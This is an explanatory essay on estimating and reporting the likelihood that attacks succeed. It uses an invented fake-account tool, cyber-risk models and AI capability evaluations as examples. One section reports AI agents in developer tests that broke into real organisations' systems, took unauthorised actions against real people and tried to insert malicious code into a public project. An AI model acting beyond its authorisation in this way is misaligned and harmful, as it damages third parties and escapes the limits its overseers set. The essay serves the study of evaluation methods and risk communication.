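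The scale has several limits. It measures reach, and people can see a message without believing it. Its categories are in order but have no fixed distance between them, so averaging ratings would be meaningless. Category 6 does not always depend on reach, because a call for violence belongs there even if hardly anyone has seen it. A rating also describes only what an operation has done so far. If one journalist mistakes a fake account for a real person, the operation can move from category 1 to category 4 overnight.

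The evaluator cannot determine the fake-account tool's category just by studying the tool. She can predict that its posts will appear on one platform, but whether they spread beyond it depends on the operator's choice of story, the audience and luck.

### AI agents that reached real organisations in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations while being tested by their developers. ITPro reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database, and that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. These cases show that the agents could get into some real, defended targets. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the organisations that agents tried and failed to enter. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the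 Hugging Face attack, but this counts as one success because they all worked on the same target.

In a third case, the testers counted the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs (8%), agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, including one to slip malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. The 8% therefore measures how often agents misbehaved, not how often their attacks succeeded. It is also hard to apply elsewhere, because some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by the intended route, and some agents reused accounts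 and files that earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

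## Estimating a chance of success that was not measured

Suppose the evaluator of the fake-account tool has read its code and tried it on a replica. Her client wants to know how likely the tool is to work on the real network. Nobody has measured that, but she can split the attempt into steps, estimate a range for the chance that each step succeeds, and multiply the ranges.

### Multiplying the steps

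She first has to decide what counts as a try and a success. Say a try is a month-long campaign with 100 accounts, and it succeeds if at least 500 real users sign the operator's petition. The table gives her estimates for three steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posts reach real users | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
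| The accounts avoid detection until the campaign ends | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| The posts have the intended effect | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| All three | 0.015 | 0.43 | 29 |

In symbols, where the bar means "given that",

P(success) = P(reach) × P(undetected | reach) × P(effect | reach and undetected).

The formula needs the share of campaigns that escape detection among those that reach users. Accounts that nobody sees draw no complaints, so they may last much longer than accounts with an audience. If 60% of all campaigns escape detection but only 20% of those that reach users do, an evaluator who puts 60% into the formula gets an answer three times too high.

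Detection contributes a factor of 6 to the total spread of about 29, more than the other two steps combined. It is also the hardest step to judge from the design, because it depends on the company's checks and staff. Testing detection is therefore most useful, unless it costs far more than testing another step. If a test narrowed the detection range to 0.3–0.4, the product would range from 0.045 to 0.29, a factor of about 6. If she instead learned that the chance of reaching users was exactly 0.7, the product would still vary by a factor of 16.

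The product reaches 0.015 or 0.43 only if all three steps are at the same end of their ranges. Analysts often account for this with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, the average result is about 13%, and 90% of results fall between 4% and 27%.

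This narrower range depends on the assumption that her errors are unrelated. But a company that quickly removes fake accounts may also limit how many people see those accounts' posts. If she has underestimated the company, she has probably set both of the first two ranges too high, and the simulation will produce a range that is too narrow.

### Ten tries

If the operator has a 13% chance of success in each campaign and the campaigns are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.87¹⁰, or 25%, so he has a 75% chance of at least one success. But the campaigns may all face the same obstacle, such as a rule that every account needs a confirmed phone number. If that rule stops the first campaign, it will stop the other nine, so the client can't calculate the chance of at least one success in ten from the 13% alone.

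| What the 13% stands for | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every try has its own 13% chance | 13% | 75% |
| There is an even chance that a rule blocks every try, and otherwise each has a 26% chance | 13% | 48% |
| A single rule decides all the tries alike | 13% | 13% |

Even a thousand tries would not raise the chance of success in the middle row above 50%. After nine failures in that case, the chance that a rule is blocking the tool would rise from 50% to 94%, and the tenth try would have less than a 2% chance of success. A real operator would probably change the program after a few failures, which could give a later try a better chance than the first.

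An evaluator who reports a chance of success over many attempts should therefore name any single factor that could make every attempt fail. She can often identify such a factor from the design, even when she can't tell how the company has configured it.

### What ten trials can show

Trials narrow an estimate of the success rate less than many people expect. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's undefended range, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would occur less than 3% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 21% and 40%.

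Ten failures out of ten are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are compatible with any true success rate up to about 26%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

These intervals account only for chance. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish how well a model does on the questions in a test from how well it would do on all similar questions. They analysed 22 language models on three tests. The intervals for all similar questions were wider, because another test-writer might have picked harder or easier ones. Some pairs of models differed clearly on the test questions, but not when the estimates covered all similar questions.

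In the same way, ten attempts on one simulated network measure success only on that network. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two sets of questions on which models averaged roughly 83%. In one set, results were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions than in the other set. If attacks on networks follow that pattern, one attempt on each of ten networks will reveal more than ten attempts on one. Neither design accounts for defenders if all ten networks lack them.

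### From test scores to probabilities

When nobody can run the trials, analysts ask experts to estimate the chance of success. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried this in a two-hour online workshop. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware for an attack on a large company.

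The experts started from a 25% chance of success for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated. They then looked at five of the Cybench hacking puzzles, ranging from one that the fastest human team had solved in 7 minutes to one that took five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The experts worked in two groups and revised their estimates after a short discussion.

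For the easiest puzzle, the final estimates ranged from 25.5% to 30%. For the hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other group both gave 38%. The average of the five estimates is 58%, but none of them was within ten points of it.

The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve very hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't settle this, because the experts disagreed about what solving a puzzle means for a real attack. A trial comparing people with and without the model would help more.

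The sample was also small. Nine experts took part, but two left early and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The remaining five had heard each other's arguments, so their opinions weren't independent. On the fourth puzzle, for example, one expert went from 40% to 55% after a discussion with colleagues who had said 55% and 60%.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

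SaferAI then built models of whole attacks, following the steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The results are in a report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they calculate

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

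They split the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, as in the fake-account example. They combine the probabilities of two alternative techniques with the formula for independent events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For two techniques that each work half the time, the formula gives the attacker a 75% chance, which is too high if the same defence stops both.

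The researchers based their inputs for a world without useful AI on incident data, case studies and reports from companies and governments, and an expert reviewed each model. They then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task from Cybench or from BountyBench, a collection of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

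The researchers approached 43 experts, nine of whom made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

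The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range, but only some of the nine did. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI starting value, apparently without noticing.

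The researchers could compare the AI's estimates with the humans' on the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities differed from the humans' by 6% on average, and its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, but eight of the nine models depend on the AI's figures.

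In seven scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, they lowered it. Murray and colleagues suspect that the decrease comes partly from how the AI sets its ranges. For quantities, they calculate the average from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6.

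Suppose the damage without AI is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $30 million, which gives an average of $6.5 million. If the estimator raises the most likely damage to $3 million but lowers the maximum to $6 million, the average falls to about $3.2 million. The expected loss has halved, although the estimator thinks a typical attack has become worse. (These amounts are invented.)

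The models also leave out any response by defenders, so they overestimate the added risk if defenders improve their protection. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which overstates the risk if a developer's safeguards work. But they may understate the chance of rare, enormous losses, which experts find hard to include in an average.

### A network that includes shared causes

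SaferAI's models are *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each variable is a point and arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the fake-account example, "the company requires a phone number" would have an arrow to each of the ten tries. If the analyst learns that the rule exists, she changes one probability and the network recalculates the chance of success for all ten tries.

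In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to judge when an AI model makes cyberattacks unacceptably likely or harmful. In their example, whether an employee opens a phishing e-mail depends on variables such as how well AI writes and how well the company filters its e-mail. The network is only an illustration, so it gives no estimate of the real risk.

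An analyst would estimate an unmeasured chance of success from test results, incident records and expert opinion, and could weight an opinion as if it were a number of observed cases. If an expert puts the probability at 30% and the analyst thinks this opinion is worth ten cases, she counts it as 3 successes in 10. If she then observes 2 successes in 20 real cases, her new estimate is 5 in 30, or about 17%. If she gives the opinion more weight, she needs more real cases to correct it when it is wrong.

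She can also vary each input to see which one changes the answer most, as the evaluator did with detection, or work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. None of these methods corrects a bad input, and Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. They also found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities.

One of their examples shows how quickly an input can go out of date. A 2022 model of AI-written phishing assumed that 30% of recipients would click on messages from human experts, and that AI would match this only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. In a 2024 experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on messages from an automated system, about the same share as for the experts' messages, and 12% clicked on ordinary phishing messages.

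### Checks against known results

These probabilities are hard to check against events. If an analyst gives an attack a 20% chance of success and it succeeds, her estimate may still have been right. To check it, she would need records of many similar attacks, including the failures, which attackers and victims seldom publish. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) therefore tested AI estimators on a related question with known answers.

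Researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, showed a panel of simulated experts how other agents had done, and asked the panel to estimate the missing rate. On three benchmarks, the estimates from panels run with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. Using the other agents' average success rate as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. On two of the benchmarks, the panel's advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the advantage there had come from prior information about them.

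This is good evidence that the panels can predict one benchmark score from others, but much weaker evidence that they can predict attacks. On CyberGym, they did worst when the hidden agent was better than any they had seen, and analysts estimating the risk from future AI models face the same problem. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say these ranges are not calibrated intervals, and an analyst who treats them as calibrated in a simulation will get a result that looks too certain.

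They also repeated both SaferAI studies with AI panels, which agreed with the human experts on most questions. This gives some reassurance that AI panels can replace human experts, but it isn't independent evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the AI learned from the same kinds of reports that the experts read.

Expert judgement has done less well against records of real incidents. OWASP, a non-profit software security group, publishes an expert ranking of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares this ranking with a large collection of incidents. Agreement was about 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the interval includes 0. The experts may have been wrong, but public records also miss many incidents, and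 the most important risks need not be the most frequent.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists validation among the field's open questions. People from both the Berkeley and SaferAI projects wrote the paper after a workshop with 22 experts. They trace the approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which estimated the chance of a disaster by combining the chances of smaller failures. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts fail, but nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI. If a model leaves out a step, it gives no range for that step.

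### The objection that the numbers are too precise

Readers may mistake a figure such as 13% for a measurement, even though every input was somebody's judgement. The inputs can also look better supported than they are when they produce a familiar total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides an assumed $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, it multiplies 500,000 attacks by a 20% success rate and a loss of $550,000 per successful attack to get $55 billion. But 250,000 attacks with a 40% success rate would give the same total, so even a correct total would not be evidence for the 20% rate. The paper describes its figures as illustrative and warns against using them without independent validation to decide whether to release an AI model.

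The Berkeley proposal replaces single figures with ranges to avoid false precision. This helps if the ranges are wide enough, but Lorenz and Fritz's results show they may not be. In SaferAI's pilot, even a wide range from 38% to 75% would have hidden the most useful finding, that the experts had split into two groups over one question.

SaferAI's researchers accept much of the objection. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, and say they publish the figures so that experts can identify disagreements and correct the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz give an example. Their AI panels disagreed with the human experts about one quantity in the ransomware study. Lorenz and Fritz read the reasons behind the estimates and traced the disagreement to an ambiguous question. After they reworded it, the AI panels gave consistent answers. Nobody would have noticed the ambiguity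 if both sides had just called the risk "high".

Assessors who leave out the number are still making a judgement. The Berkeley researchers found that AI companies often define unacceptable cyber risk with words such as "meaningful" and "significant", without saying how much that is. A company that releases a model because it gives attackers no "meaningful" help has still decided that the added risk is small enough, but outsiders can't correct its estimate because they don't know what it was.

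This is a strong argument for publishing an estimate, but it gives no reason to believe the estimate. Other people can find a mistake in the arithmetic or an unclear question by reading the model, but they usually need a test or a record of real attempts to find out that a probability is wrong.

The client may not need an exact probability. Suppose the network expects one campaign with the fake-account tool, a successful campaign would cost it $100,000, and a new check would stop the tool completely. At a 1.5% chance of success, the check saves $1,500 on average, and at 43% it saves $43,000. If the check costs $1,000, the network should buy it wherever the true chance lies in that range. If it costs $20,000, the decision depends on where in the range the true chance lies, so the network has a reason to pay for a test of detection first. If that test showed that the tool avoids detection at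 most 20% of the time, the largest expected saving would fall to $14,400, which is less than the check costs.

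## How to word the finding

The evaluator has estimated a range for the fake-account tool's chance of success and has to explain it to a client who may read only one sentence of her report. If that sentence is "This would evade detection", he won't learn that she never ran the tool on the network.

To judge a finding, a reader needs the eight things in this table. The entries for the fake-account tool are invented.

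| What the finding states | Entry for the fake-account tool |
|---|---|
| The object and its version | Version 1.4 of the program, which the client supplied on 2 March |
| The access the assessor had | All the source code and the network's public help pages, but nothing from inside the network |
| What she ran and what she only read | She ran the sign-up part on a replica and only read the part that writes posts |
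| Her assumptions about the platform | The network asks for a confirmed phone number and doesn't limit accounts per device |
| Which way each gap pushes the result | Nobody was watching the replica, so its success rate is probably too high |
| Likelihood and confidence, separately | "The accounts are unlikely to last through a month-long campaign. Our confidence in this is low, because we know the network's checks only from its help pages." |
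| When the finding may be out of date | 1 September, or the next change to the sign-up page if that comes first |
| What observation would change it | Most accounts in a test batch are still active after a month |

The version matters because people who disagree about a system are sometimes talking about different versions of it, as Voatz and the MIT researchers were. Epoch AI describes a similar confusion over Claude Mythos Preview. Some people said it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. This was about right for an early version, which some evaluators had tested, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

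For the second and third entries, the MIT researchers' list of the changes they made to the Voatz app is a good model.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, directs American intelligence analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. The evaluator knows from the code that the program submits a phone number, but she is only assuming that the network has no limit per device. If there is such a limit, most of her other estimates are too high.

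The assessor can say in which direction each gap biases the result without knowing how large the effect is, as AISI did when it called its undefended range easier than many real networks. She can't know when the network will next change its checks, but she can find out how often it has changed them before and use that to choose an expiry date for the finding.

The last entry should describe something a person could see. "Further evidence may alter this judgement" is true of every judgement, so the client can't learn from it what to look for.

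### Two sentences rewritten

"This would evade detection" omits the version and the conditions, and an outsider usually can't verify it. They can see whether an account is still active, but the company may have noticed the account and be watching it, perhaps so that it can remove a whole batch at once. X took no action against Radivojevic and colleagues' bot, but that doesn't prove X failed to detect it. "Stayed active" is safer than "evaded detection".

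Here is what she could write instead, again with invented results:

- After a design review: "Version 1.4 can complete every sign-up step that the network's help pages describe. If the network also limits accounts per device, the program will stop at that limit. We read the code but did not run it."
- After a test on a replica: "Version 1.4 opened accounts in 46 of 50 attempts on a copy of the sign-up service with every check that the network has described. The network may have other checks, and nobody was watching the copy, so the real success rate is probably lower."
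- After a live test: "With the network's permission, version 1.4 opened 50 accounts on 2 June, and 31 were still active a week later. They posted nothing, so users had no reason to report them."

Sentences like these can sound evasive to a client who has asked whether the tool would work. ODNI warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The evaluator should therefore also estimate how likely the tool is to work, even if she has only reviewed the design, and say what her estimate depends on.

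"This would not work" is an overclaim too. Suppose that an earlier version, 1.1, has no way to receive text messages:

- After a design review: "Version 1.1 cannot receive the code that the network texts to new users. If the network always asks for the code, this version cannot open an account. A programmer could probably add the missing part in a day."
- After a test on a replica: "Version 1.1 opened no accounts in 60 attempts on a copy with only the checks that the network has described. We expect the real service to be at least as strict."
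- After a live test: "Version 1.1 opened no accounts in 60 attempts on the real network between 2 and 9 June. We did not change the program when it failed, as a real operator probably would."

All three reassurances include the version number, because a client who reads that "the tool" doesn't work may stop worrying about version 1.2. The replica's missing staff don't weaken the second reassurance, since their absence made the test easier for the program. But if the replica had blocked a type of phone that the real network accepts, the 60 failures would be weak evidence about the real network.

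### Words for likelihood

Readers of a finding may not take "unlikely" and "probably" to mean what the writer intended, so intelligence agencies assign these words probability ranges. The American ranges are in ICD 203, and the British ones are in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
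|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
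| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more worrying. A 50% chance has a term on the American scale but falls between two terms on the British one. An assessor who uses these terms should therefore say which scale they come from.

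She also has to say what the word applies to. With a 13% chance of success per campaign, the fake-account tool is "very unlikely" to succeed in one campaign but "likely" to succeed at least once in ten, if the campaigns are independent. Her full range for one campaign, 1.5% to 43%, runs from "almost no chance" to "unlikely", so no single term covers it and she should print the range.

Sherman Kent, who helped to found American intelligence analysis, described the problem in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read the estimate took it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

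Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested readers more systematically in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. They showed people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines its probability words as numerical ranges. Readers typically gave the words values closer to 50% than the panel intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". They came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared next to the word in the sentence.

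These readers were members of the public reading about the climate, and a security team might understand the estimates better. But printing "unlikely (20–45%)" takes almost no effort. The experiment measured whether readers understood the estimate, not whether the estimate was right, so it doesn't address the objection that numbers can make a guess look like a measurement.

PHIA prefers words to figures such as 55% because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. *IC's Struggle to Express* recounts that the US Defense Intelligence Agency took the opposite approach in January 1976, when it began experimenting with percentages in two of its main series of reports. The agency eventually dropped the trial, though some of its later estimates still gave probabilities as numbers. A numerical range next to a word is a reasonable compromise, since it gives numbers without suggesting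 that the analyst can tell 55% from 56%.

### What a confidence level adds

Suppose the evaluator thinks an account has a 35% chance of lasting a month, either because 35 of 100 test accounts lasted that long on the real network or because she read a help page and guessed. The likelihood is the same, but her confidence should be much higher in the first case. The confidence level helps the client decide whether to pay for a new test, which would probably change the first estimate very little but could change the second a lot.

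ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the accounts are unlikely to last" is hard to read because "high" and "unlikely" seem to contradict each other.

Separating the sentences hasn't ended the confusion. In a 2019 paper that the US government released in 2024, researchers at National Intelligence University (2024) argue that agencies define confidence differently and that "moderate" seems to have become the default. They add that the same factors matter for both judgements. They write that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" can sensibly go with moderate confidence, but "almost certainly" with low confidence makes no sense.

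They are right about that example. Evidence too poor to support a judgement is usually too poor to justify a probability close to 0 or 100%. An evaluator who knows the network's checks only from a help page shouldn't write that the accounts will "almost certainly" survive. A well-established base rate could justify an extreme probability, but then her confidence wouldn't be low.

Giving a reason next to the confidence level removes much of the problem that leads the university's researchers to consider dropping levels altogether. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. With the rating, they explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. For the fake-account tool, the explanation might read, "Our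 confidence is low because we have seen only the network's public pages and it can change its checks overnight. A week's test with the network's permission would raise our confidence."

### Labels for software flaws

People who report software flaws often use fixed labels instead of sentences. Version 4.0 of CVSS, the severity score, includes a field for *exploit maturity*. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* defines it as a measure of how likely attackers are to use a flaw, judging by the available techniques, exploit code and known attacks. It has four possible values:

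- *Attacked* means that somebody has reported an attempted or successful attack, or that a tool exists which makes attacks easier.
- *Proof-of-concept* means that demonstration code is public but the assessor knows of no attacks and no such tool.
- *Unreported* means that she knows of no public demonstration code, attacks or tools.
- *Not defined* means that she has no reliable information.

A flaw can be labelled "attacked" even if nobody has attacked it, because the existence of an attack tool is enough. A flaw labelled "unreported" may still have a working exploit that someone has kept private. The labels describe what people know about attacks in general and don't predict what will happen on one company's network.

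"Unreported" and "not defined" affect the score in opposite ways. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a program that handles these scores, counts "not defined" as "attacked", which is the worst-case assumption. "Unreported" lowers the score because somebody has looked for attacks and found none. An assessor who writes in sentences should keep the same distinction, because "We found no reports of attacks" is informative only if she searched for them.

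Software suppliers use a different set of labels in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which tells customers whether a known flaw affects a particular product. As NTIA's *VEX one page summary* explains, a product may contain a flawed component that nobody can exploit there, for example because the product leaves out the faulty code or has other protections. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) gives the four possible statuses:

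| Status | What the supplier is telling customers |
|---|---|
| Not affected | They don't have to do anything about this flaw |
| Affected | They should take the action that the statement describes |
| Fixed | These versions contain a repair |
| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet and will provide an update |

"Not affected" is a design-level assessment, though by a supplier with full access to the product. If the supplier gives a reason, such as "the product never runs the faulty code", an independent researcher has something to check. Otherwise customers have only the supplier's word, as outsiders did when Boeing said that its defences prevented Santamarta's attack. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) adds that these statements cover known risks, that many attackers combine several flaws, and that new ones may emerge. "Not affected" therefore applies to one flaw in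 one product and does not mean that the product is secure.

More assessors could use the label "under investigation." It lets a supplier admit that it doesn't know, without implying that the product is safe, and it commits the supplier to an update.

### Reporting rules for AI evaluations

An AI evaluation usually produces a score, and the writer has to say what it measures. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues propose a template for this in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024): "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". For the fake-account tool, the amount might be the share of accounts, the concept might be survival for a week, and the instances might be 50 accounts on a replica.

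Whether the 50 accounts are a fair sample depends on the population the finding describes. They are a fair sample of "all accounts that version 1.4 could open on this replica", but they aren't a sample of "accounts on the real network" at all. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to know how often a search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. Testers who deliberately provoke it would greatly overestimate the rate.

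Figures from real systems can mislead in the same way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines crash reports from self-driving cars. A company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to report a crash, so a count of crashes doesn't show whose cars are safer. Likewise, if a social network reports removing two million fake accounts, its checks may be good or it may have had a great many fake accounts. A reader would need to know how many it missed to judge the checks.

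On 30 January 2026, the US agency NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked for comments by 31 March. The draft describes voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. They apply only to automated tests.

Under Practice 3.3 of the NIST AI 800-2 draft, evaluators should qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports this practice and recommends adding a warning that a single run doesn't establish that a model can do something reliably. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

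They also point out that two models with the same score can fail in different ways. Suppose each breaks into 70% of test networks. The first always succeeds on the same seven networks out of ten and fails on the other three, while the second has a 70% chance on any network each time it tries. A company that wants a dependable assistant would probably prefer the first, because it can learn which tasks not to give it. But the second is more dangerous to a company that is attacked repeatedly, since at least one of two attempts would succeed 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). A report that gives only "70%" hides this difference, but a table of results for each network would show it.

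For trials with people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has 33 guidelines and a table showing which wording each kind of validity supports. In such a trial, the evaluator could give the fake-account tool to half of a group of beginners and count how many accounts each person opens on a replica in a day.

| Kind of validity | What she can write if it is sound | What she still can't write |
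|---|---|---|
| Construct: does the measure fit the concept? | "We measured how many accounts people could open." | "We measured how much influence they could gain." |
| Internal: did the tool make the difference? | "Access to the tool increased the number of accounts." | "It would do so on any network." |
| External: where else does the result hold? | "We expect a similar result for beginners on services like this one." | "We expect it for experts, or for the next version." |
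| Statistical: how large and certain is the effect? | "The increase was 12 accounts per person (95% interval 5 to 19)." | "The increase is large enough to matter." |
| Transparency: can others check the work? | "Another team reran our analysis and got the same figures." | "The result is therefore correct." |

The guidelines also give a model sentence for the main finding, and suggest that a claim that doesn't fit it probably goes too far. For Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, it would read roughly: "Among 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks. Applying this to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence."

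This sentence is much better than "AI helps novices make viruses" or "AI doesn't help novices". But a hurried reader might remember the estimate of 1.4 and forget that the interval includes no effect. The sentence also leaves out that Hong and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, which a careful writer would add. Nobody has yet shown that studies which follow the guidelines turn out better.

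Many published results lack much more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects public test results for 5,816 AI models and flags what is missing. It checks whether a result comes with the settings needed to repeat it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with others. About 96.5% of the results, grouped by model, benchmark and measure, lacked at least one basic setting. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the time.

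The system gathers its data largely automatically, so it may count some details as missing when a document does contain them. Even so, most readers of a benchmark score can't repeat the test or compare the score with others. A completed card would let them do both, but someone would still have to argue that the score applies to a real, defended network.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with more dangerous subjects, starting with tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets criteria in six areas to make the reports easier to reproduce and compare. According to the trial guidelines, it covers benchmark tests but not randomised trials, so a developer that runs both would need both sets of rules.

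### "We cannot rule it out"

AI companies sometimes have to decide how to treat a model before tests have established what it can do. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for models that could cause severe harm. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

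OpenAI had used similar reasoning before. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, as a precaution. In July 2025 it had done the same for ChatGPT agent in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

"We cannot rule out that the model can do this" is a statement about the company's evidence. It would be true even if the model lacked the ability, provided the tests were too weak to show that. A headline that turns it into "OpenAI says its model can do this" reports a demonstration the company hadn't claimed. OpenAI did place Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, but that was a new, stronger statement and doesn't change what the August one meant.

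The weaker statement can still justify an expensive safeguard, just as a small chance that the fake-account tool works can justify a cheap new check. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, it is worth buying when the chance that the model has the ability is above 1%. An American intelligence analyst would describe a 3% chance as "almost no chance", but the company should still pay for the safeguard. Scoring "not defined" as "attacked" in CVSS is a similar precaution, and the score should not be read as a report of an attack.

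Critics suspect hype because a company may benefit if people think its product is dangerously powerful. Anthropic was accused of this over Mythos Preview, which it considered dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe.

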